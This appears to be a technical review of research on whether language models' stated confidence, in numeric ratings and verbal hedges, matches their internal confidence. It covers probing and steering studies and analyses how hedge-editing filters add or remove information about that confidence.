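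Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that information is lost when a model puts its probabilities into words. If a model reports 9 whether its probability is 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60, no later processing of the ratings can recover the difference. A wider range of ratings can preserve the order of the probabilities, but this doesn't make the ratings accurate. In their statistical analysis, more widely spread ratings went with both a higher correlation and a larger distance between ratings and probabilities.

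Prompts changed the models' confidence ratings but did not make them match internal confidence better. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question, the models reported higher confidence, but their ratings correlated less with their probabilities. Telling the models to reflect the probabilities in their final layer made no significant difference.

Stated confidence still helped identify correct answers in a small test with GPT-4.1 nano. The model answered each question 16 times, and a simple majority vote gave 73.1% accuracy. Weighting each vote by one of three verbal confidence levels, from "uncertain" to "very confident", raised accuracy to 75.3%. Weighting by ratings from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. Stated confidence therefore retains some information about which answers to trust, and in this test the finer scale retained more.

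### Hedges that nobody asked for

A user who asks an ordinary question sees only the hedges the model adds on its own. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, examined these hedges in five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing its main subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt didn't mention uncertainty, and the researchers themselves rated how sure each answer sounded.

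The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a hedge carried some information. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. A filter that deleted these hedges would merge the two groups into one with an error rate of about 44%.

But the models hedged only about one answer in six, and the AUROC was 0.56. In most pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, neither answer has a hedge, so the two tie. An AUROC based only on whether each answer has a hedge would be 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57, close to the published figure.

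The incomplete questions are harder because a model has to guess the missing subject before it can answer. The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of these cases. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. Yet they hedged their wrong answers about as often in both versions (27.3% and 22.3%, not a statistically significant difference). The models mentioned the missing information or stated what they had assumed in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

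The 75.3% probably overstates how many wrong answers sounded certain, because the raters classed phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. The online service returned no token probabilities, so Sadi and colleagues could compare hedges only with errors. The model may have been internally confident in some of the wrong answers it gave without hedging.

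### Could a model use "perhaps" in its own sense?

A faithfulness score is based on what hedges mean to people, so a model can score low even when its hedges track its internal confidence. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" whenever its sample consistency is about 0.9 and "probably" whenever it is about 0.5. It would score badly, but anyone who learned this pattern could recover its confidence from its hedges. Deleting the hedges would remove that information.

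Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and Arman Cohan tested this defence in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They define the marker internal confidence, or MIC, of a hedge E as the average confidence of the model in the sentences where it uses E:

MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ C(s)

S is the number of sentences that contain E, C(s) is the sample consistency of sentence s, and the sum runs over those sentences. If a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences with consistencies of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the MIC of "perhaps" is 0.9. Each model has a separate MIC for each hedge on each dataset. Sentences without a hedge are grouped together and have their own MIC.

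Researchers calculated MICs for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The prompt told the models to hedge when uncertain, using no more than one hedge per sentence. A model's hedges can work as a private code for its confidence only if each hedge keeps roughly the same meaning across tasks and different hedges stand for different levels of confidence.

The hedges' meanings were fairly stable within a dataset. When Liu and Cohan used MICs from the training questions to predict a model's confidence in sentences from new questions, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 if the new questions came from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 if they came from another. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In eight of the 13 models, MICs had a correlation of at least 0.60 with accuracy on the dataset, so the same word tended to stand for more confidence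 on easy datasets than on hard ones.

Different hedges were also hard to tell apart by their MICs. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of a model's MICs was on average between 8% and 29% of their mean. For example, if the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 17% of that, most hedges have MICs between about 0.66 and 0.94. The models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, so uniform confidence across sentences does not explain the similarity.

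The best evidence for a private code was that most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to another. But the unhedged sentences produced much of this agreement, as the average rank correlations between datasets show:

| Model | With unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
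| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

In four of these five models, the consistent part of the code was mostly whether the model hedged at all. The defence therefore holds only in a weak form. A model may well be less sure when it hedges, but we can't learn much from whether it chose "perhaps" or "probably". An editor therefore does more damage by deleting every hedge than by replacing one hedge with another, at least judging by how the model itself uses hedges.

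Liu and Cohan's measure also shows that prompts like MetaFaith's can make the choice of hedge even less informative about a model's confidence. They gave four models a prompt that described the models as good at sensing their uncertainty, and the MICs of different hedges moved closer together in all four. The standard deviation fell from 29% to 13% of the mean in Llama 3.1 8B and from 22% to 15% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the suspicion that part of MetaFaith's gain in cMFG comes from more uniform hedging, but doesn't prove it.

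### How much of the gap comes from the measurements?

Stated and internal confidence can also appear unrelated because one or both are badly measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much it matters how token probability is measured. They collected answers and stated probabilities from five models on four datasets (20 combinations). They then kept each answer and its stated probability fixed and changed only the text before the answer when calculating its token probability.

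In one version, the answer followed the bare question. In another, it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The average length-normalised token probability of the same answers was 0.15 in the first version and 0.73 in the second. Their ranking by token probability also changed, and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.70 in both versions, so they looked better than token probabilities with the bare question and worse with the original prompt.

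Most of this change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, not from the request for a probability. This is plausibly because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a short answer has a low probability because of its form, even if the model assigns a high probability to its content. A study that measures token probabilities without prompting for a short answer could therefore miss a real link between those probabilities and stated confidence.

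This objection is weaker against Zhang and colleagues, whose models chose from fixed options. When Kim and Kang had models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, changing the preceding text shifted the difference between AUROCs by only 0.043 on average and never changed which was higher. Zhang and colleagues also found that removing their question about confidence had little effect on the models' probabilities.

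Asking a model for hedged wording may disrupt its internal confidence more than asking for a rating. Terranova and colleagues measured the probabilities models gave to the option letters in multiple-choice questions and found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 under a plain prompt. When the models saw examples and then gave a hedge with their answer, the ECE of these probabilities was 0.28. Comparing a hedged answer with probabilities from an unhedged run may therefore mix two different states of the model.

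#### Unstable reports of confidence

Stated confidence also has measurement problems. Kim and Kang put different answers into the prompt and had the models add a probability to each. On one dataset, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 0.114. Across the datasets, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model.

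Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had five Qwen2.5 models express their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and by choosing to answer or pass in a game where a correct answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two. The three measures agreed weakly at best, although measures of one stable quantity should agree closely. The rank correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the game, and 0.247 between labels and the game.

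Part of the problem was that the numerical ratings clustered near the top of the scale, with about 87% at 90 or higher. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of those highly rated questions in the game. A model that was really at least 90% sure should always answer, because its expected score would be at least 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. It should pass only when its confidence is below two thirds.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a probe that predicted, before the model answered, whether its sampled answers would disagree. Across all models and datasets, the rank correlation was only 0.086. It rose to 0.83 after they recalibrated both signals separately for each combination of model and dataset. Like the higher correlation between averages in Zhang and colleagues' study, this increase mostly reflects that some combinations were harder than others, so it doesn't mean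 that the models' stated confidence tracked their internal confidence from one question to the next.

Better measurements of internal confidence would probably raise some of the published correlations, but the models' output limits how high they can go. If a model reports 95% for nearly every answer, its users can't tell which answers it is internally more confident in, however carefully a researcher measures the underlying probabilities.

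### Does instruction tuning help?

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Two 2026 studies found conflicting effects of this training on the calibration of stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that it worsened calibration, with an average ECE of 0.287 for instruction-tuned models' ratings and 0.191 for base models' ratings. Terranova and colleagues found that it generally improved calibration.

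Terranova and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities of the option letters were best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedges, and finally percentages the models stated. Instruction tuning usually worsened the calibration of the letter probabilities and of agreement among samples, although both became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. It improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages.

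The conflict most likely arose because the base models received more help. Zhang and colleagues gave them two worked examples with answers and confidence ratings, while the instruction-tuned models got only a description of the format. In a separate test, they found that the ratings in the examples changed how widely a model spread its own ratings, so the examples may have given the base models an advantage.

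Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement in their study to the need to follow instructions and produce structured output. A base model that can't do this reliably may give poor confidence reports whatever its probabilities are. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, for example, the one base model gave valid replies almost every time but used essentially only two of the five verbal labels, "certain" and "no idea". They had to drop their planned comparison with the instruction-tuned version.

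This explanation is still unproven. Terranova and colleagues also tried a hedging prompt with five examples, and the two studies differ in their models, languages and forms of stated confidence. Testing it would require giving the same examples to base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

Both findings also concern only calibration, and a less informative signal can be better calibrated. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, after recalibration, the verbal labels had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), but they separated high-accuracy questions from low-accuracy ones only about half as well.

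There is only slight evidence that instruction tuning improves the match between stated and internal confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the average correlation between the two was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference just short of statistical significance. The instruction-tuned models' ratings were also further from their probabilities. Many of those probabilities were close to 1, so there was little variation for the ratings to track. Liu, Yona and colleagues compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Without an instruction to hedge, average cMFG was 0.45 and 0.47 for the base models and 0.51 and 0.52 for the tuned ones, about what a model gets by always sounding certain.

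## What produces a statement of confidence inside the model

A model's stated confidence might match its internal confidence poorly because the model derives it from its answer probabilities and loses precision when it turns them into words. If so, a filter that deletes hedges removes an imprecise expression of internal confidence. Alternatively, the model might derive its stated confidence from something else, in which case the hedges may not have expressed its internal confidence even before the filter removed them.

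Researchers study what produces a statement of confidence by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict a property such as whether an answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it.

Activation steering tests whether the model does use it. Researchers take the average activations for high-confidence answers and subtract those for low-confidence answers. This gives a direction, and they add a multiple of it while the model runs:

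new activations = old activations + α × direction

If a larger α makes the model state higher confidence, the direction influences the statement.

### A second assessment of the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked it to rate its confidence in them. Steering the token just after the answer changed the rating, even though that token comes before the request for a rating. Steering the token from which the model generates its answer had no effect.

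They also replaced the activations just after a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer to another question. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activations just after the answer explained 38%. This suggests that the model reassesses an answer after writing it and bases its rating mostly on that second assessment.

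### Readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence predicts. A model first answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence on a ten-label scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Later, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit, which would send the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. It had not been told about this choice when it gave its rating.

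Four models answered without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The questions came from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Kumaran compared each rating with the calibrated token probability of the chosen option, using the difference between two AUROCs:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

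The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model commits to has higher confidence than one it withholds. A positive gap means that a confidence score predicts whether the model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. The median gap over the eight combinations of model and dataset was 0.13 for the ten-label ratings and 0.02 for token probability.

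The table gives the AUROCs on SimpleQA. Its last two columns use the remainder of the rating after subtracting what a linear fit to token probability predicts.

| Model | Rating: correctness | Rating: abstention | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention | Remainder: correctness | Remainder: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
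| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Token probability often predicted abstention as well as the ratings did, and it did better for GPT-4o. The ratings were notable for how poorly they predicted correctness.

A positive gap doesn't prove that a rating contains anything besides evidence about the answer. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below 0.7, the rating would predict abstention perfectly, however well or badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings what token probability could predict and tested what was left. Across the eight combinations, the median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49, about chance, for correctness. When Kumaran did the reverse and removed from token probability what the ratings could predict,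 the medians were 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. Token probability thus kept information about both abstention and correctness, while the ratings kept information only about abstention.

Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to its answer. The confidence ratings still contain some information about whether the answer is correct, but part of each rating reflects commitment and is unrelated to correctness.

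The remainder could also come from an error that affects both the rating and the choice to answer. For example, familiar names in a question might raise a model's rating and its tendency to commit without making its answer more likely to be right. The remainder would then predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. "Readiness to commit" therefore describes what the ratings predict but doesn't fully explain where they come from. On either explanation, the ratings contain something that the answer probabilities do not.

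The pattern held without the abstention prompt's warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the median gap for ratings across the eight combinations was still 0.16. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, also had a median gap of 0.16. The comparison with token probability is weaker for these models because the probability of the final option captures little of the uncertainty spread over their long chain of reasoning.

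#### Evidence from activations and steering

Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. A probe for whether the model would later abstain had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe for correctness. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions (cosine similarity −0.01).

Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 as it chose whether to commit to an answer or abstain. The steering direction came from answers with high and low confidence ratings, with the part it shared with the direction for token probability removed. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, plausibly because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The direction specific to token probability also changed the model's choices, which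 therefore depend on both directions.

This is the most direct evidence for the commitment account, but it comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the directions for ratings and token probability had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, so Kumaran did not try to steer them separately. Ghosh and colleagues also found a near-zero correlation between small Qwen2.5 models' ratings and their choices to answer or pass, which fits badly with the account. However, those ratings clustered near the maximum, which may have hidden a relationship.

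### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared stated confidence with accuracy, measured as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts at a question. They call stated confidence "faithful" when it matches this accuracy, not when it matches the model's own probabilities.

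In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on the activations before the answer predicted accuracy with a correlation of 0.80. The cosine similarity between this probe and one for stated confidence was below 0.04 in every layer. That alone is weak evidence that the model represents the two separately, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and found that a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

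The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar compared directions based on average activations and found cosine similarities as high as 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating followed by a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", although they recorded the activations before the model had written any reasoning.

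They interpret the results as a failure of readout, meaning the model contains information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support, since its probes had AUROCs 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence did on factual recall and logical reasoning.

But a probe can perform well even if the model hasn't assessed its own knowledge. In 9 of 11 cases with factual questions, Ghosh and colleagues' probe, at its earliest useful layer, predicted disagreement among sampled answers no better than a simple classifier based on the words in the question. A probe's output can also reflect the model's commitment to an answer. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the output moved with the answer that Qwen2.5 7B kept during the dialogues.

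#### Steering stated confidence towards accuracy

Miao and Ungar use their two directions to correct stated confidence. Before the model answers, the accuracy probe estimates the chance that the answer will be right. A program then looks up how strongly to steer the model to make its stated confidence match that estimate on average. If the probe estimates 0.4 and the model would normally state 0.9, the program steers the stated confidence down towards 0.4.

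On a set of mathematics problems, steering the model's confidence rating reduced the expected calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The model solves each problem in a separate run, so the steering doesn't affect its answer.

The improvement comes from the probe, and steering only makes the model state the probe's estimate. A program could print that estimate beside the answer without steering the model. The method also aims to match stated confidence to how often the answers are correct, rather than to the model's own probabilities.

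### Turning verbal uncertainty up and down

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied uncertainty expressed in words, which is closer to hedging than a numerical rating is. They compared activations at the end of questions that models answered with high verbal uncertainty to those at the end of questions answered with low verbal uncertainty. The comparison gave a direction in activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, adding this direction made answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. A direction derived from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

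Ji and colleagues then used this direction to match the wording to the semantic entropy of the model's sampled answers. When a detector flagged an answer as probably wrong, they steered by an amount that depended on the gap:

steering strength = semantic entropy − verbal uncertainty

They rescaled semantic entropy to make the two comparable and set the steering strength to zero if the result was negative, so the steering could add doubt but not remove it. The table gives average results on three sets of factual questions, as percentages of all questions. The figure for hedged errors is their figure for all errors minus their figure for confident errors.

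| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | about 0 → 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | about 0 → 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | about 0 → 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | about 0 → 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident errors fell in all four models, but many of them became refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, while hedged errors rose by only 3.4. A user who wants a tentative answer therefore gains less than the fall in confident errors suggests.

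Some of the effect also came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. When Ji and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B in a random direction, confident errors on one dataset fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as low as the 19.0% they got with the uncertainty direction. On another dataset, the uncertainty direction was clearly better, reducing confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for a random direction.

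### Do hedges, refusals and ratings share a mechanism?

Ji and colleagues studied a direction that controlled both hedges and refusals, while Kumaran studied ratings, as did Miao and Ungar. Findings about ratings may not apply to hedges if a model produces the two differently.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this in Qwen3 4B with short logic puzzles. For example, a pencil is in one of three boxes, and the story rules out either one box or two. If it rules out only one, then depending on the prompt, the model should write that the pencil "might" be in a given box, reply "I don't know" or choose a score below 5 on a 1-to-5 scale.

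Researchers used a transcoder, which breaks a layer's computation into many separate features, to find 20 features that made the model more likely to use words such as "might". They then tripled the strength of these features in cases where the model had wrongly expressed certainty.

| Form of expression | Wrongly certain on uncertain puzzles | Errors corrected by tripling the features |
|---|---|---|
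| Hedge | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

Hedges and refusals therefore share part of a mechanism in this model. The result for scores is harder to interpret because the model gave the top score an average probability of 0.95 in the cases it got wrong, so the features may have influenced the score without being strong enough to change it. Even two kinds of rating can differ within one model. In Kumaran's study, the rank correlation between the ten-label ratings and the numerical ones was 0.51 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA and 0.03 for Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro.

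Mazzaccara and colleagues also found that certainty was the model's default. Suppressing the 20 uncertainty features removed every expression of uncertainty from answers that had correctly contained one, but suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on answers that were correctly certain. If other models work this way, an unhedged answer may only mean that nothing triggered a hedge, so a hedge is more informative than its absence. But the uncertainty in these puzzles comes from missing information in the story, and a model that is unsure of a fact may hedge through other features.

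### Does editing break a link or replace one?

If stated confidence has its own source, editing it may do less damage than it first appears. In Kumaran's eight combinations, a linear fit to token probability explained only 2% to 16% of the variation in the ten-label ratings. Replacing a model's hedges with ones based on sample consistency could therefore make its stated confidence match its internal confidence more closely.

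Suppose two answers both have a consistency of 0.6, but the model writes "It is A" for one and "It is possibly B" for the other because it is more ready to commit to A. If the editor uses "likely" in both, the wording matches each answer's consistency better. The reader can no longer tell which answer the model was more ready to commit to, but Kumaran's evidence suggests that knowing this would help little in judging which one is right.

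Some of the hedging that the editor discards may still help predict errors. Ji and colleagues found that semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty together predicted errors better than semantic entropy alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They counted refusals as non-errors, which may account for part of the gain.

The argument also applies only to edits based on a confidence signal. Deleting a hedge without consulting such a signal removes any link between the hedge and the model's internal confidence, and doesn't replace it. Even if stated confidence comes from a separate source, its link to internal confidence may be strong, since a model's second assessment of an answer could agree closely with its probabilities.

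Much of the evidence for a separate source comes from ratings that a model gives after answering. In "It is probably A", the hedge comes before the answer, so an assessment made after the answer can't have produced it. Ji and colleagues' direction is available by the end of the question and could influence such a hedge, but these studies didn't test whether the direction also reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

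Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, so the evidence about mechanisms comes from a few open-weight models, most with 4 to 31 billion parameters. Larger models may differ. Ji and colleagues found that, before any steering, the average correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.28 to 0.34 in the three smaller models they tested and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B. One large model can't establish a trend, but if the correlation does rise with size, deleting hedges would remove more information from larger models' answers than these experiments suggest.

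## Adding or deleting hedges without reading the model's confidence

Hedges can be added or deleted without extra samples or access to the model's probabilities. An operator can put the same warning on every answer, a style filter can cut "I think", and a second model can shorten a reply without any information about how sure the first model was. Some of these edits separate stated from internal confidence, but the simple argument that all of them must do so has a faulty step.

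### The argument for separation

The argument has three steps:

1. The editor has no estimate of the model's internal confidence in the answer.
2. Its choice of hedge therefore does not depend on that confidence.
3. The hedge therefore tells a reader nothing about that confidence.

If step 2 holds, step 3 follows, because a hedge that is equally common on confident and doubtful answers can't help a reader tell them apart. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) meets this condition by design, because its experiment on readers used explanations that were randomly given a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not they contained an error.

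A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes the argument more general. Suppose a model's internal confidence C influences its draft D, and an editor turns the draft into a final text E without any other information about C. Then:

I(C; E) ≤ I(C; D)

I stands for mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. Editing can lose information about the model's confidence but can't add any, no matter how capable the editor is.

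The edited text can carry no more information about the model's confidence than everything the editor sees, including the question, the answer and the phrasing as well as the draft's hedges. This limit doesn't determine whether a reader can use the information. If a model writes "perhaps" when it is confident and "probably" when it isn't, an editor that knows this habit can swap the two words. The swap adds no information, but an ordinary reader will understand the text better.

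### One hundred answers before and after editing

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with an internal confidence of 0.9 and 50 with an internal confidence of 0.5. The draft hedges 10 of the confident answers and 30 of the doubtful ones, so 75% of the hedged answers are doubtful (30 of 40), compared with 33% of the unhedged answers (20 of 60). If an editor hedges every answer or deletes every hedge, readers can no longer use hedging to tell the two groups apart, and they know only that 50% of all the answers are doubtful.

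The table also includes two milder edits, applied to randomly chosen answers. Telling the two groups apart perfectly would provide 1 bit of information per answer. The last column is based on an assumed decisiveness of 0.7 for hedged answers and 1.0 for unhedged ones.

| Edit | Doubtful share of hedged answers | Doubtful share of unhedged answers | Information (bits) | Average faithfulness (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
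| None | 75% | 33% | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Hedge everything | 50% | No such answers | 0 | 0.80 |
| Delete every hedge | No such answers | 50% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Delete 40% of the hedges | 75% | 42% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Hedge half of the unhedged answers | 57% | 33% | 0.03 | 0.79 |

Hedging everything removes the information in the draft's hedges but slightly raises average faithfulness, for the same reason that a constant hedge can score well on cMFG. A developer who looked only at the faithfulness score would conclude that the filter had improved the answers.

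Randomly deleting hedges leaves the remaining ones as informative as before, but makes an unhedged answer weaker evidence that the model is confident. Deleting only 40% of the hedges removes more than half of the information that hedging gives about the model's confidence. Randomly adding hedges makes a hedge weaker evidence that the model is uncertain, while unhedged answers mean what they did before.

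A blanket disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is milder than hedging every sentence. It appears below every answer, so it doesn't distinguish one from another, but it leaves the draft's own hedges in place, and the 75% and 33% still hold. Information is lost only if the operator treats the disclaimer as a substitute for those hedges and removes them.

### Does an editor need an estimate?

The weak step in the argument is from 1 to 2. An editor's choices can depend on the model's confidence even if the editor never estimates or considers it. Suppose the model never hedges, and a filter adds "possibly" to every answer that contains a date. If 10 of the 50 confident answers and 30 of the 50 doubtful ones contain dates, the filter produces the same 75% and 33% as the draft in the example.

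This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the dates were already in the draft. For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, the same question and answer always have the same token probabilities, so in principle the pair determines the model's internal confidence. The inequality therefore places no useful limit on an editor that sees both, although the editor usually lacks the function that maps the pair to the model's confidence.

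Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, emphasise the opposite point, that very different internal states can produce the same output. A near-tie between several options and a confident choice may both end in "It is A". An editor that sees only that answer cannot distinguish the two cases. Seeing the question as well helps somewhat, since a model is likely to be surer of the capital of France than of a minor poet's birth year.

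#### How much can an outsider learn?

An editor could partly learn when to hedge from the model's record of correct and incorrect answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned language models to predict whether another model's answers were correct. When the predictors saw only the question, Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama 3 70B's success with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do as well.

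Their later results are more convincing. A Qwen3 8B model trained on the records of eight models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for answers from Gemma 3 27B. It transferred well to other models but less well to new datasets. It also did substantially better when it saw the full response rather than just the chosen option, so the phrasing of a draft contains useful cues. If an operator has graded some earlier answers, an editor can also look up how the model did on similar questions, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) proposes.

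An outside editor is probably weakest on facts that the model being edited knows and other models don't, or the reverse. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe reading the other model could do well by predicting that model's success. When only one of the two was right, a model's own activations were about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics.

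These predictors estimate correctness rather than internal confidence, so an editor using a good one will add an unfaithful hedge when the model is confidently wrong. To predict internal confidence, a developer would have to sample the model repeatedly on many questions and train the editor on the resulting consistency scores. This seems feasible, since Ghosh and colleagues' word-based classifier mostly matched an early probe at predicting disagreement on factual questions. The editor would then have an estimate of the model's internal confidence, so it would no longer be editing blindly.

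#### Cues in the draft's wording

One version of the rewriting system by Yeh and colleagues chooses hedges based on how confident the draft answer sounds. Three small language models rate the draft's confidence, and a curve fitted to earlier correct and incorrect answers adjusts the rating. Another model then rewrites the answer with hedges that match the adjusted rating. On three sets of questions, this version cut the calibration error of the wording by 38% to 43% on average. The reduction was 45% to 59% when the system instead used the spread of meanings across 20 sampled answers.

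By the data-processing inequality, the wording-only version cannot add information that the draft's wording lacks. It normally keeps the confidence ratings in the same order, so two answers that sounded equally sure in the draft will still sound equally sure. Much of the gain may come from making an overconfident model sound less sure in every answer, which improves calibration but doesn't help a reader find the doubtful ones.

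An editor can't reliably judge the model's confidence from the draft's hedges unless it also knows the task. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that the confidence a hedge signals shifts between datasets, so an editor that has learned what "perhaps" means in trivia answers may misread it in mathematics.

### Whose confidence does an added hedge express?

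An editor may also have information that the drafting model lacks. Suppose the drafting model answers A in all ten samples, but a better-informed editor doubts this and writes "It is possibly A". If A is false, the hedge helps the user, but it expresses the editor's doubt rather than the drafting model's confidence.

This matters if the user takes the hedge as a prediction of what the system will do. For Yona, Geva and Matias, a faithful "I am uncertain" means that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Here, a user who asked ten times would read "It is possibly A" every time.

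Users deal with the whole system, so the hedge should arguably express the system's confidence. We can measure that in the same way, by running the drafting model and editor together ten times and comparing the final answers. If the editor changes only the hedges, the final answers agree exactly as often as the drafts did, so the system's sample consistency is the same as the drafting model's, regardless of how the editor would rate the answers.

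The result is different if the editor can also replace answers. Suppose six of ten drafts give answer A, three give B and one gives C, and the editor changes every B and C to A. The system now answers A every time, so its consistency is 1.0, and a hedge that matched the drafting model's 0.6 would understate it.

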